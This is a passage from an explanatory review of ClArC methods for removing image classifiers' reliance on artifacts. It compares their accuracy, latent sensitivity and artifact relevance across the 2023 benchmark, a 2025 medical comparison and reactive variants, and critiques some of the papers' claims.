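Dreyer and colleagues inserted three of the four artifacts themselves. They brightened 20% of the hand radiographs from one of five age groups, hid a text message in 8% or 12.5% of the melanoma images, and put a timestamp on half of the tench images. The fourth dataset, about 33,500 photographs from the celebrity collection CelebA, already had an artifact. Only 6% of the blonde people in it wear a collar, so the networks learned to treat a collar as evidence against blonde hair. Because some networks pick up an artifact more readily than others, Dreyer and colleagues adjusted the hidden message to each network.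 It is therefore safer to compare methods within one network than across networks.

All ClArC variants used signal-CAVs, and every model was fine-tuned for ten epochs. P-ClArC used Vanilla fine-tuning followed by the projection, so any difference between P-ClArC and Vanilla should come from the projection alone.

### Accuracy on images with the artifact

The table shows accuracy in percent on the biased test sets. The last column gives the range of standard errors in each row.

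| Data | Network | Vanilla | RRR | A-ClArC | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | Std. error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiographs | VGG-16 | 49.8 | 49.8 | 69.0 | 77.4 | 77.7 | 1.2–1.4 |
| Radiographs | ResNet-18 | 46.3 | 47.9 | 57.4 | 70.7 | 74.2 | 1.2–1.4 |
| Radiographs | EfficientNet-B0 | 44.3 | 49.6 | 54.2 | 35.1 | 70.3 | 1.3–1.4 |
| Skin lesions | VGG-16 | 34.9 | 42.8 | 49.5 | 49.0 | 57.0 | 0.9–1.0 |
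| Skin lesions | ResNet-18 | 56.8 | 61.1 | 65.0 | 59.9 | 71.2 | 0.9–1.0 |
| Skin lesions | EfficientNet-B0 | 62.9 | 68.7 | 72.8 | 29.6 | 75.6 | 0.9–1.0 |
| ImageNet | VGG-16 | 43.5 | 49.6 | 60.9 | 62.6 | 62.6 | 0.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 52.9 | 59.1 | 63.3 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 0.7 |
| ImageNet | EfficientNet-B0 | 53.2 | 59.1 | 69.9 | 54.6 | 70.8 | 0.6–0.7 |
| Faces | VGG-16 | 82.8 | 91.2 | 90.4 | 60.8 | 92.6 | 1.6–3.3 |
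| Faces | ResNet-18 | 58.3 | 74.7 | 62.9 | 64.4 | 75.3 | 2.8–3.2 |
| Faces | EfficientNet-B0 | 58.3 | 75.6 | 60.6 | 55.0 | 77.6 | 2.7–3.3 |

RR-ClArC has the highest accuracy in eleven of the twelve cases and ties with P-ClArC in the other, VGG-16 on ImageNet. In seven of the twelve, however, the next-best method is at most two points behind, which is within the uncertainty of the comparison. With VGG-16 on the radiographs, RR-ClArC beats P-ClArC by 0.3 points, or about four of the 1,261 test images. On ImageNet, another ClArC variant is always within a point, and on the faces RRR is within two. The clear leads, between 2.8 and 16.1 points, are all on the radiographs and skin lesions.

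The standard errors for the radiographs and skin lesions match those expected from the number of test images alone. For example, an accuracy of 78.8% on 1,261 images has a sampling error of 1.2 points, which is the value in the paper. The standard errors therefore don't measure how much the results would change if someone repeated the fine-tuning with a different random seed. But all methods were tested on the same images, so a difference between two methods may be more reliable than their separate standard errors suggest.

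RR-ClArC also had an advantage in tuning. Dreyer and colleagues could choose the best of 22 penalty strengths for it in each case, while A-ClArC and P-ClArC have no such setting. A different layer might have improved those two, but the layer stayed the same throughout. RRR also had 22 strengths to choose from, so tuning cannot explain RR-ClArC's lead over it.

Averaged over the twelve cases, biased accuracy was 54% for Vanilla, 57% for P-ClArC, 61% for RRR, 65% for A-ClArC and 72% for RR-ClArC. P-ClArC's average is low because of a few very bad results. It was much better than A-ClArC on the radiographs with VGG-16 and ResNet-18, but with EfficientNet-B0 it did worse than no correction on three of the four datasets.

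### Accuracy on clean images

The same failures appear on clean data. P-ClArC reduced EfficientNet-B0's clean accuracy on the skin lesions from 84.2% to 19.7%, and VGG-16's on the faces, a task with only two possible answers, from 93.7% to 56.6%. ResNet-18 lost 21 points on the skin lesions. But in seven of the twelve cases, P-ClArC's clean accuracy stayed within half a point of Vanilla's or rose slightly, so users have to check its effect for each network and dataset.

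Overlap between the CAV and useful features probably explains some of these losses, but their size suggests that the head also performs poorly because the activations it receives are unlike those it was trained on. Fine-tuning would let the head adapt, and A-ClArC and RR-ClArC, which fine-tune the model using the same CAVs, never lost more than 6.5 points.

EfficientNet-B0 with P-ClArC was also ten points more accurate on skin lesion images with the hidden message than on clean ones. The projection gives both groups the same value along the CAV, so the difference should come from the message's effects in other directions. A correction that captured the whole artifact would make the two accuracies nearly equal.

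Dreyer and colleagues' claim that RR-ClArC does not significantly hurt clean accuracy is true in most cases. But EfficientNet-B0 fell from 84.2% to 78.7% on the skin lesions, a drop of about five times the standard error of the difference. ResNet-18 fell from 75.1% to 71.1% on the radiographs, and EfficientNet-B0 from 96.6% to 92.0% on the faces. Averaged over all twelve cases, RR-ClArC and A-ClArC each lowered clean accuracy by a little under two points.

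Whether such a loss is worthwhile depends on how often the artifact will appear in use. If it appears equally often with every class, the break-even frequency can be calculated from the accuracy changes. For ResNet-18 on the radiographs, RR-ClArC loses 4.0 points on clean images and gains 27.9 on brightened ones, so it improves overall accuracy if more than $4.0 / (4.0 + 27.9)$, or about one in eight, of the images are brightened. For EfficientNet-B0 on the skin lesions, it loses 5.5 points and gains 12.7, so more than about 30% of the images must contain the artifact. A user may still prefer the corrected model below that level if errors caused by the artifact are especially harmful.

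After this correction, ResNet-18 was also more accurate on the brightened radiographs (74.2%) than on the clean ones (71.1%). Brightening adds no information about bone age, so a network unaffected by it should do equally well on both. The difference is less than twice the combined standard errors, but it may mean that brightness still affects the network's predictions in a way that happens to help on this test.

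### When the measures of reliance disagree

RR-ClArC has the lowest latent sensitivity in eleven of the twelve cases. The exception is VGG-16 on ImageNet, where the results table gives 0.30 for P-ClArC and 0.33 for RR-ClArC (the paper's text mistakenly names RRR as the lower one). For the timestamp and the collar, artifact relevance often gives a different picture:

| Case | Method | Biased accuracy | Latent sensitivity | Artifact relevance |
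|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0, faces | Vanilla | 58.3% | 1.47 | 26.1% ± 2.8 |
| | RRR | 75.6% | 1.09 | 14.3% ± 1.8 |
| | RR-ClArC | 77.6% | 0.00 | 21.3% ± 2.5 |
| EfficientNet-B0, ImageNet | Vanilla | 53.2% | 3.02 | 18.6% ± 1.6 |
| | A-ClArC | 69.9% | 1.39 | 18.9% ± 1.9 |
| VGG-16, faces | Vanilla | 82.8% | 0.92 | 13.6% ± 1.3 |
| | P-ClArC | 60.8% | 1.24 | 4.3% ± 0.6 |

RRR and RR-ClArC reached about the same biased accuracy with EfficientNet-B0 on the faces. RR-ClArC removed all reliance on the collar as measured by latent sensitivity, while RRR removed about a quarter. RRR did better on artifact relevance, so each method scored higher on the measure closer to its own penalty.

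One reason for the disagreement is that artifact relevance adds up absolute values, so contributions that cancel in the output still count. Suppose the artifact in the constructed example has two parts, $u_1$ and $u_2$, which each equal 2 when the artifact is present. Before the correction, the head gives both parts a weight of 0.4, so the artifact adds 1.6 to the logit. Afterwards, the weights are 0.4 and -0.4. The CAV points equally along both parts, so the latent sensitivity is zero, and the complete artifact no longer affects any prediction. But the two parts receive relevance of +0.8 and -0.8, so the artifact's share of the relevance is $1.6 / (1.0 + 1.6)$, or 62%, the same as before the correction.

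In this example, latent sensitivity gives the better answer, but only when both parts of the collar are visible. If a scarf hid half of the collar, the remaining half would shift the logit by 0.8 again. Collars vary in shape and visibility, so an average effect of zero along one direction does not guarantee zero effect in every photograph.

The frozen layers could also keep relevance on the collar. If a channel responds to both hair and collars, the head cannot use its response to hair while ignoring its response to collars. RRR doesn't need frozen layers, so it can change what the channel detects. Results from the other networks fit this explanation. On the faces, RR-ClArC reduced the collar's relevance by 83% in VGG-16, which has the most trainable layers, but by only 53% in ResNet-18 and 18% in EfficientNet-B0.

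Finally, some of the relevance may be legitimate. Dreyer and colleagues generated the collar masks from CAV heatmaps, and long hair often falls over a collar. A network that correctly uses this hair would appear to rely on the artifact.

The other two cases in the table show that artifact relevance can be misleading in either direction, so a low share means little unless accuracy is also good. A-ClArC recovered most of EfficientNet-B0's lost accuracy on ImageNet without reducing the timestamp's relevance. P-ClArC reduced the collar's relevance in VGG-16 by two thirds, but the network could then barely tell blonde hair from other hair.

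TCAV scores can also be misleading. For ResNet-18 on the radiographs, P-ClArC's score of 60.3% is slightly closer to the ideal 50% than RR-ClArC's 39.2%, although latent sensitivity is 17 times higher with P-ClArC. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, RRR changed the TCAV score from 100% to 7.7%, so the timestamp went from consistently raising the tench score to mostly lowering it, about half as strongly.

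### P-ClArC's sensitivity figures

The paper does not state where it takes the gradient to measure P-ClArC's latent sensitivity. A gradient taken before the inserted layer would give a sensitivity of exactly zero, but the benchmark values range from 0.30 to 13.79, so the gradient must have been taken elsewhere.

*Reactive Model Correction* places the projection directly after layer $l$ in its pseudocode, so the gradient at that layer's output would give a sensitivity of zero. Dreyer and colleagues therefore probably took the gradient after the projection. Their software may instead have treated the correction strength $\gamma(x)$ as a constant, which would give the same result. The projection must have been switched on, because P-ClArC uses the Vanilla model's weights and would otherwise have the same sensitivity. For VGG-16 on the radiographs, the sensitivity fell from 5.58 with Vanilla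 to 1.67 with P-ClArC.

If so, these values describe only the head of the corrected network and should not count against P-ClArC in a ranking of methods. The same applies to its TCAV scores, including the 100% for EfficientNet-B0 on the skin lesions.

The sensitivity in that case rose from 5.39 to 13.79. Since the weights had not changed, the projection must have moved the activations to a region where the head's output changes much more steeply. This supports the idea that unfamiliar activations contributed to the drop in clean accuracy to 19.7%.

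### Time, labels and tuning

Dreyer and colleagues timed ten runs of each method on an NVIDIA V100 graphics card. An epoch of A-ClArC took about 2% longer than an epoch of Vanilla fine-tuning for VGG-16 and at most 1% longer for the other networks. RR-ClArC added about 20% for VGG-16, 8% for ResNet-18 and 15% for EfficientNet-B0. RRR added 73% for VGG-16 and 24% for ResNet-18, but for EfficientNet-B0 an epoch took more than eight times as long on average. They traced this to the parameter update, where the software must differentiate the input gradient through the whole network.

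The average of 20% for VGG-16 comes mostly from the face dataset, where RR-ClArC added 67%, compared with 2% on the radiographs, 3% on the skin lesions and 10% on ImageNet. A likely reason is that loading and preparing the images limits the speed on the larger medical images, so the graphics card can do the extra work while it would otherwise be idle. Vanilla fine-tuning took about 5.4 milliseconds per skin lesion image and 1.5 per face.

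Searching for $\lambda$ widens the gap in computing time. For VGG-16 on the radiographs, one ten-epoch run of A-ClArC takes about 15 minutes, while the 22 runs of the RR-ClArC search take 5.7 hours. For EfficientNet-B0 on the skin lesions, the full search takes 6.6 hours with RR-ClArC and 3.5 days with RRR.

P-ClArC needs no fine-tuning or search, and once the CAV exists, it does not need the original training data. It is therefore the only one of the three that works on a finished network with just a set of labelled examples. The other two also need enough training data to fine-tune the head.

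RRR's need for masks matters less if software can draw them. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) made masks from CAV heatmaps, which require only ClArC's yes-or-no labels. They compared these automatic masks with exact ones on skin lesion images with a black circle and on endoscopy images with a timestamp. With VGG-16, RRR reached biased accuracies of 73% and 95% with the automatic masks, and 73% and 96% with the exact ones. With ResNet-50, a deeper relative of ResNet-18, accuracy was eight and six points lower with the automatic masks. For artifacts with a clear location, RRR can therefore work with only ClArC's labels, sometimes with little loss of accuracy.

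### The medical comparison of 2025

*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* comes from the same group at Fraunhofer HHI. It compares RRR, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC on medical data but leaves out A-ClArC. Besides the two datasets above, it includes chest radiographs with increased brightness. In each dataset, Pahde and colleagues inserted the artifact into 10% or 20% of the training images of one class. They tested VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT), a type of network that divides an image into patches and lets them exchange information instead of using convolutions throughout. The table gives clean and biased accuracy in percent, with exact masks for RRR:

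| Network | Data | Vanilla | RRR | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Skin lesions | 85 / 25 | 82 / 73 | 42 / 58 | 82 / 64 |
| VGG-16 | Endoscopy | 97 / 67 | 97 / 96 | 78 / 88 | 96 / 95 |
| VGG-16 | Chest radiographs | 83 / 53 | – | 77 / 78 | 83 / 82 |
| ResNet-50 | Skin lesions | 87 / 28 | 84 / 51 | 82 / 59 | 86 / 76 |
| ResNet-50 | Endoscopy | 97 / 62 | 97 / 82 | 83 / 92 | 97 / 96 |
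| ResNet-50 | Chest radiographs | 81 / 44 | – | 72 / 76 | 82 / 79 |
| ViT | Skin lesions | 81 / 27 | 77 / 59 | 81 / 30 | 81 / 31 |
| ViT | Endoscopy | 93 / 42 | 92 / 54 | 93 / 43 | 93 / 42 |
| ViT | Chest radiographs | 80 / 25 | – | 80 / 32 | 80 / 31 |

RR-ClArC again did well on the convolutional networks. It restored nearly all of the lost accuracy on the chest radiographs and endoscopy images, and it never lowered accuracy on clean images by more than three points. But RRR did nine points better with VGG-16 on the skin lesions, and it also did better with the vision transformer. RR-ClArC's consistent lead over RRR in the 2023 benchmark therefore does not extend to every artifact and network. Both methods are worth trying where an artifact has a clear location.

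P-ClArC improved accuracy on biased images in all six cases with convolutional networks, but reduced accuracy on clean images in all six. The largest drop was for VGG-16 on the skin lesions, from 85% to 42%. Pahde and colleagues attribute such losses to suppressing related features that the network needs. They also point out that a projection gives the network no chance to learn another way to classify the images. For VGG-16 on the skin lesions, a conditional version of P-ClArC kept accuracy at 84% on clean images and reached 59% on biased ones.

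The measures of reliance give conflicting results here too. For ResNet-50 on the endoscopy images, P-ClArC reduced the timestamp's relevance from 51% to 18%, while RR-ClArC reduced it only to 34% but was more accurate on both test sets. The relevance result contradicts Pahde and colleagues' statement that RR-ClArC outperformed the other methods on all metrics for ResNet-50.

They also tested the methods on electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity from 12 leads (measurement channels). In half of the training recordings from patients with an enlarged left ventricle, they replaced the first second of one lead with a constant high value. When every test recording had this artifact, the uncorrected network wrongly reported the condition in 43% of patients without it. RRR reduced this to 32%, RR-ClArC to 9% and P-ClArC to 2%, with no loss of accuracy on recordings without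 the artifact.

Overall accuracy fell only from 96% to 94% when the artifact was present, so it hardly reveals the problem. The network predicts 23 conditions, and a 43% error rate on one of them lowers the average over all 23 by only about two points. TCAV is even less helpful. Its distance from the ideal 0.5 rose from 0.06 before the correction to 0.10 after P-ClArC, which would suggest that the most successful correction had made the problem slightly worse.

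### The failure on vision transformers

The ClArC results in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* hardly support its summary's claim that the methods successfully mitigated biases in vision transformers. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC raised the transformer's biased accuracy by at most seven points, and after RR-ClArC the gap between clean and biased accuracy was still about 50 points on all three datasets. Yet RR-ClArC had reduced latent sensitivity to 0.00 on each dataset, from 1.47 on the skin lesions, 0.45 on the endoscopy images and 0.38 on the chest radiographs.

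A stronger penalty would probably not have helped. On the skin lesions and endoscopy images, the best $\lambda$ on the validation set was 10, the lowest value Pahde and colleagues tried, whereas the convolutional networks needed at least a billion. P-ClArC removes the same direction by a completely different method and achieved almost the same accuracies. Both results suggest that the CAV missed most of the artifact's effect on the output.

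At the transformer's last layer, SVM-CAVs identified the images with the artifact almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.97 for the black circle, 0.99 for the timestamp and 1.0 for the brightness, so difficulty detecting the artifact does not explain this. As in the earlier example with correlated noise, a direction that detects an artifact very well can still be the wrong one to remove.

The late layer may be part of the problem. Suppose a channel $c$ near the end of the constructed network encodes the predicted class, +1 for A and -1 for B. In training, the artifact appears only on A samples, for which $c$ is +1 with or without it. A CAV that compares A samples with and without the artifact therefore has no component along $c$. But when the artifact appears on a B sample, $c$ changes from -1 to +1 and the prediction is wrong. Removing the CAV's direction does not correct this error, and latent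 sensitivity along the CAV can be zero while the error remains.

Skip connections could have a similar effect. They carry information around each transformer block and add it back afterwards. If the correction acts inside the last block, it cannot reach artifact information that bypasses the block. RRR has neither limitation, since it penalizes the gradient at the pixels and can change the earlier layers, which may be why it helped more.

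Correcting the transformer at an earlier layer, after the residual connection has added a block's input to its output, would test both explanations. Pahde and colleagues describe the layer as an additional setting users must choose, and warn that a poor choice can worsen the overlap between the artifact and useful features.

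## Limiting the correction to certain classes or inputs, 2023 to 2024

A timestamp is an artifact for the fish class "tench", because the date of a photograph has nothing to do with the fish in it. But ImageNet also has a class "digital clock", and displayed digits are good evidence for that class. If a network represents timestamps and clock displays along similar directions, suppressing its response to timestamps for every class will make it worse at recognizing clocks.

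Suppose $u$ is the amount of digits in an image, and a photograph of a digital clock has $u = 2$. The network gives this photograph a score of $0.8u - 1$ for "tench", $0.6u$ for "digital clock" and 0.5 for "wall clock". The scores are 0.6, 1.2 and 0.5, so the network correctly predicts a digital clock. If P-ClArC sets $u$ to 0, the scores become -1, 0 and 0.5, and the network predicts a wall clock.

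Overall accuracy hardly reveals such losses. If 20 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes each lose ten points, the average falls by only 0.2 points.

### Penalizing a single class score

RR-ClArC can avoid this harm by setting the "tench" entry of the vector $m$ to 1 and all others to 0, so it penalizes only the gradient of the "tench" score. In the clock example, this pushes the 0.8 towards zero and does not act on the 0.6. The scores then approach -1, 1.2 and 0.5, and the model still classifies the image as a digital clock.

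Dreyer and colleagues tested this on ImageNet. For each pretrained network, they selected the 20 classes whose logits rose most when a timestamp was added to clean images. They then corrected the networks and compared accuracy on clean images from these classes with that of the Vanilla model. For VGG-16, A-ClArC and P-ClArC significantly reduced accuracy, while RR-ClArC with the penalty on "tench" alone did not. RRR also preserved accuracy when it penalized only the gradient for "tench". When RR-ClArC penalized all classes, accuracy on the selected classes fell much as it did under A-ClArC and P-ClArC, so the restriction to one class explains the difference.

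Some of the lost accuracy may not have come from legitimate use of digits. VGG-16's list includes "digital clock", "scoreboard" and "web site", but also "bathing cap" and "nematode", for which digits are hardly a sensible clue. The lists for ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0 include "carton" and "jigsaw puzzle", two classes with their own artifacts that Anders and colleagues had corrected. Accuracy on these two classes may have dropped partly because the network had stopped using another shortcut.

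P-ClArC lowered accuracy on the related classes for EfficientNet-B0 too, but raised it for ResNet-18. Dreyer and colleagues explain that projection also adds the artifact direction to samples that have less of it than the reference level. If the reference in the clock example were $u = 3$, the photograph's "digital clock" score would rise from 1.2 to 1.8.

However, a wall clock without digits would get the same boost towards "digital clock". Accuracy on the related classes includes the additional digital clocks the network recognizes, but not the wall clocks it now gets wrong. Such errors were probably few, since ResNet-18's overall clean accuracy was 67.0% with P-ClArC and 66.7% without it.

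Penalizing only one class score can also leave part of the artifact's effect in place, because predictions depend on differences between scores. In the two-class example used earlier for RR-ClArC, the scores are $0.5s + 0.4u$ for A and $-0.5s - 0.4u$ for B. A penalty on A's score alone can remove its $0.4u$ term, but the artifact still lowers B's score. The B sample with the artifact then gets a logit of $-1 + 0.8 = -0.2$, so it is classified correctly, but half of the artifact's effect remains. Training on the classification loss could even restore the full effect by changing B's weight on $u$ to $-0.8$, with the penalty still at zero. With 1,000 classes, many scores would have to change this way to restore the full effect. The test on the related classes used clean images, so it could not have detected the problem.

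### Projecting only when a condition holds

P-ClArC changes activations that all classes share, so it cannot be limited to certain classes by selecting their scores. In *Reactive Model Correction*, Dilyara Bareeva and colleagues at Fraunhofer HHI instead apply it only to certain inputs, a method they call Reactive ClArC (R-ClArC). Their motivating example is a network that recognizes horses by the hurdles in the picture. Suppressing hurdles may also suppress stripes, which the network needs to tell zebras from horses.

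For each known artifact, the user specifies a condition. The method then processes an input as follows:

1. Run the network and keep the activation $a(x)$ at layer $l$.
2. Determine which artifacts meet their conditions.
3. If none do, return the original output.
4. Otherwise, project out the CAVs of those artifacts and run the head on the result.

Bareeva and colleagues tested two conditions for applying the correction, separately and together. The class condition holds if the network predicts a class that the user has linked to the artifact. The artifact condition holds if a linear SVM detects the artifact in the activation. The projection itself uses signal-CAVs, because SVMs are better at detecting the artifact and signal-CAVs are better at removing it. Bareeva and colleagues also proposed, but did not test, correcting only when a heatmap shows that the artifact contributed to the prediction,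 when the input belongs to a cluster of undesirable prediction strategies, or when an expert decides to intervene.

The class condition would leave the digital clock uncorrected, because the network does not predict "tench". The artifact condition might correct it, since a timestamp detector could also respond to the clock's digits. However, the artifact condition can take less compute, because the output of a detector at layer $l$ is available before the head runs. The class condition needs a complete prediction first, then a second run of the head for every corrected input.

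### Several artifacts at once

If several artifacts meet their conditions, the projection has to remove all their directions together. Let the columns of $V$ be the CAVs and $z$ the mean activation of samples free of all these artifacts. The corrected activation $p$ should be as close as possible to $a$ and have the same component as $z$ along every CAV, so that $V^\top(p - z) = 0$. The shortest such move is a combination of the CAVs, $p = a - V\lambda$. Inserting this into the constraint gives $V^\top V \lambda = V^\top(a - z)$, and solving for $\lambda$ gives

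$$p = a - V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top(a - z).$$

The matrix $V^\top V$ contains the inner products between the CAVs. If the CAVs are perpendicular and have unit length, it is the identity matrix, and one can subtract each component separately. If they overlap, subtracting the components separately removes the shared part twice.

For example, take $v_1 = (1, 0)$ and $v_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, and an activation that differs from $z$ by (1, 0). Its components along the two CAVs are 1 and 0.6. Subtracting both leaves (-0.36, -0.48) instead of the correct (0, 0). Multiplying the components by $(V^\top V)^{-1}$ turns them into 1 and 0, because the first direction accounts for the whole difference. Projecting out one CAV after the other does not generally work either. If the difference is (0, 1), projecting out $v_1$ changes nothing, and then projecting out $v_2$ leaves (-0.48, 0.36), which now has a component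 along $v_1$.

The inverse does not exist if one CAV is a linear combination of the others. If two CAVs are almost parallel, the inverse exists, but the second dimension that the projection removes depends on the small difference between them, which may be mostly estimation error.

Projecting out each independent CAV removes one dimension from the network's representation, so the damage can grow with the number of artifacts. Bareeva and colleagues illustrated this with two classes in three-dimensional space and two artifacts in one of the classes. Projecting out both CAVs left only one dimension for distinguishing the classes, and many samples of the artifact-free class crossed the decision boundary. Under the class condition, these samples did not move because the network already assigned them to the right class.

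### Tests on artificial birds

Bareeva and colleagues then used two versions of the computer-generated birds from the CAV comparisons. In the first, they put a green box next to a third of the class 0 birds and relabelled those birds as class 1, so the box became a backdoor. The second version had ten classes and used ten background objects as artifacts. Half of its class 0 birds had one to ten of these objects in the background. Under the class condition, the correction applied only when the model predicted class 1 in the first version or class 0 in the second.

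The table gives accuracy in percent on clean birds and on birds with the artifacts:

| Artifact | Network | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | Class condition | Artifact condition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green box | VGG-16 | 98.8 / 27.3 | 59.9 / 0.0 | 98.8 / 27.3 | 95.2 / 3.0 | 98.8 / 27.3 |
| Green box | ResNet-18 | 98.8 / 12.1 | 40.1 / 100 | 40.1 / 100 | 97.6 / 97.0 | 97.6 / 97.0 |
| Green box | EfficientNet-B0 | 99.4 / 6.1 | 91.6 / 3.0 | 99.4 / 6.1 | 99.4 / 3.0 | 99.4 / 6.1 |
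| Ten objects | VGG-16 | 91.8 / 97.0 | 4.6 / 100 | 91.8 / 97.0 | 87.6 / 100 | 91.8 / 97.0 |
| Ten objects | ResNet-18 | 93.3 / 100 | 3.6 / 100 | 93.3 / 100 | 92.6 / 100 | 93.3 / 100 |
| Ten objects | EfficientNet-B0 | 86.6 / 97.0 | 10.7 / 0.0 | 83.4 / 0.0 | 82.9 / 1.5 | 83.4 / 1.5 |

The combined condition kept clean accuracy within about three points of the uncorrected network's in every case, while P-ClArC often reduced it drastically. Artifacts and classes overlapped heavily. For EfficientNet-B0, the cosine between one object's CAV and the average direction of a class was 0.90.

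ResNet-18's rise from 12.1% to 97.0% on birds with the green box is the only clear success against an artifact, but it is doubtful. P-ClArC's 40.1% on clean birds and its F1 score (an accuracy measure that here gives both classes equal weight) are exactly what a network gets if it assigns every clean bird to class 0. Judging by the numbers, all the test birds with a box belonged to class 0. With the artifact condition, the network could therefore score 97% because the projection makes it assign birds with a box to class 0. It would probably have misclassified a class 1 bird with a box.

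For VGG-16, P-ClArC's scores match those of a network that always predicts class 1. The class condition projects only birds that the network already assigns to class 1, so they stay in class 1 and the correction does not change accuracy. Yet the box's share of the heatmap relevance fell from 22.7% to 11.3%. The artifact condition lowered accuracy on birds with the box, because the projection sent even more of them to class 1.

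With the ten object classes, EfficientNet-B0 correctly classified almost none of the birds with artifacts after any of the corrections. Removing a helpful shortcut naturally lowers accuracy somewhat, but guessing among ten classes would get about 10% right. These experiments are good evidence that applying the correction only under certain conditions protects clean inputs, but little evidence that the projection repairs the inputs it does change.

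### Tests on medical images

The skin lesion images contain natural artifacts. Band-aids and skin markers often accompany ordinary moles, and skin markers and light reflections often accompany benign keratoses, another harmless type of lesion. Bareeva and colleagues linked the artifacts to these classes and also made a test set with a reflection pasted onto every image. The table gives accuracy in percent on clean images and on those with the pasted reflection:

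| Network | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | Class condition | Artifact condition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 79.5 / 20.1 | 63.8 / 56.8 | 78.2 / 47.7 | 79.2 / 27.6 | 79.2 / 27.4 |
| ResNet-18 | 83.3 / 50.1 | 61.0 / 45.1 | 83.3 / 59.5 | 83.0 / 46.2 | 83.0 / 50.3 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3 / 57.9 | 51.5 / 51.7 | 78.6 / 65.7 | 83.5 / 59.8 | 84.4 / 63.0 |

Here the correction helped on images with the artifact, most of all with the class condition, which gained 8 to 28 points on the reflections and lost at most 7 on clean images. The artifact condition preserved EfficientNet-B0's clean accuracy better but helped much less on the reflections, where ResNet-18 did slightly worse than without correction. The ResNet-18 result contradicts the paper's statement that R-ClArC consistently outperformed the uncorrected models on this test set.

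Bareeva and colleagues attribute such shortfalls to conditions that fail to trigger the correction. The SVMs had identified reflections with 92% to 98% accuracy on held-out data, but they were trained on natural reflections, and this test used pasted ones.

Bareeva and colleagues computed the CAVs used for projection from copies of the same images with and without a pasted artifact, which users may not have. For the band-aid in EfficientNet-B0, these CAVs had an average cosine of 0.45 with the actual change in activations, compared with -0.08 for CAVs computed from naturally occurring examples. Projecting along the latter would remove little of the band-aid's effect, regardless of which classes or inputs the correction was limited to.

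In their 2025 medical comparison, Pahde and colleagues also tested a reactive version of P-ClArC. On ResNet-50, it matched the uncorrected network's clean accuracy on skin lesions, endoscopy images and chest radiographs. Its accuracy on biased images was within a point of P-ClArC's. The artifacts in these datasets looked the same in training and testing, which probably made them easier to detect than the pasted reflections.

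Even so, the reactive version reached 60%, 92% and 76% on the biased images, 3 to 16 points below RR-ClArC. A condition only prevents unnecessary projections and doesn't make the necessary ones more accurate. The group that developed the method ran both tests. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* left out R-ClArC because it was too recent.

### When the condition is wrong

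The class condition relies on a prediction that the artifact may have caused, which can be useful. If a timestamp raised only the "tench" score, every error it caused would be a wrong "tench" prediction and would trigger the correction. But the timestamp also raises the "web site" score. If it causes the model to classify a photograph of a bird as "web site", a condition that lists only "tench" will not trigger the correction. An artifact that lowers a class's score is even harder to handle, because the wrong prediction could be any other class.

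The correction can also remove evidence for the correct class. Suppose the digital clock has a larger display, with $u = 6$. The scores are now 3.8 for "tench", 3.6 for "digital clock" and 0.5 for "wall clock". The wrong prediction triggers the projection, which sets $u$ to 0 and again produces "wall clock". The penalty on "tench" alone would give the correct prediction, because it leaves the "digital clock" score at 3.6.

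When an image has several artifacts, one can hide the effect of another. Suppose a melanoma image has both a band-aid and a reflection, and the band-aid has the stronger effect, so the network predicts an ordinary mole. The class condition then removes the band-aid but not the reflection. The reflection may now make the network predict a benign keratosis, but the algorithm evaluates the conditions only once, so it returns this prediction.

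The artifact condition avoids this dependence on the prediction, but its detector needs a threshold. In the original constructed example, a threshold of $u = 1$ classifies a B sample at (-0.5, 0.9) as clean. Its logit is $-0.5 + 0.72 = +0.22$, so the network wrongly assigns it to A, and the error goes uncorrected. False alarms are most likely for clean inputs that resemble the artifact, such as lesions on pale skin, which strongly activated the reflection's CAV in ResNet-18. The projection also changes the activation most for these inputs, and Bareeva and colleagues note that the pale skin could itself matter for the diagnosis.

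## Independent tests with scarce data and few artifact labels, 2026

ClArC's developers could usually insert the artifact themselves, so they had as many labelled images as they needed. A user with a few hundred medical images and an artifact that is hard to reproduce has a harder task. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Ole Delzer and Sidney Bender, April 2026) tested P-ClArC and RR-ClArC under such conditions. A month earlier, *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) compared A-ClArC and P-ClArC with a new method, using only 20 clean images.

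Neither team was neutral. Delzer and Bender belong to the Machine Learning Group at the Technical University of Berlin, as does Klaus-Robert Müller, a co-author of the original ClArC paper. Bender also developed Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), one of the competing methods. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) had already reported that CFKD outperforms P-ClArC and RR-ClArC.

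### Nine small datasets

Delzer and Bender used five collections of images, each with two classes and one artifact:

| Collection | Task | Artifact |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Is the small square dark or bright? | Brightness of the background |
| Smiling | Is the person smiling? | Opacity of a watermark |
| Blond | Is the person blond? | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Does the tissue contain breast cancer? | Colour cast, which depends on the hospital |
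| Follicles | How mature is the ovarian follicle? | Size of the follicle |

They drew two datasets of 1,000 images from each of the first four collections, 800 for training and 200 for validation. In the symmetric version, 98% of one class and 2% of the other have the artifact. In the asymmetric version, half of one class and 2% of the other have it. Images that break the correlation, which I will call counterexamples, are very rare. A group that makes up 1% of the data has eight training images and two validation images. Follicles has only 1,507 images, so they used it as it was.

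All the networks were ResNet-18s trained from random weights. On symmetric Squares, the uncorrected network scored 97.5% on the validation images but 51.1% on a test set with equal numbers from all four groups (each class with and without the artifact). The main measure is average group accuracy, the mean accuracy across these four groups.

### When projection needs fine-tuning

Picture the constructed example as a chart, with the true signal $s$ running from left to right and the artifact $u$ running upwards. In the symmetric case, the samples are distributed like this:

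| | Left: class B | Right: class A |
|---|---|---|
| Top: with artifact | 1% | 49% |
| Bottom: clean | 49% | 1% |

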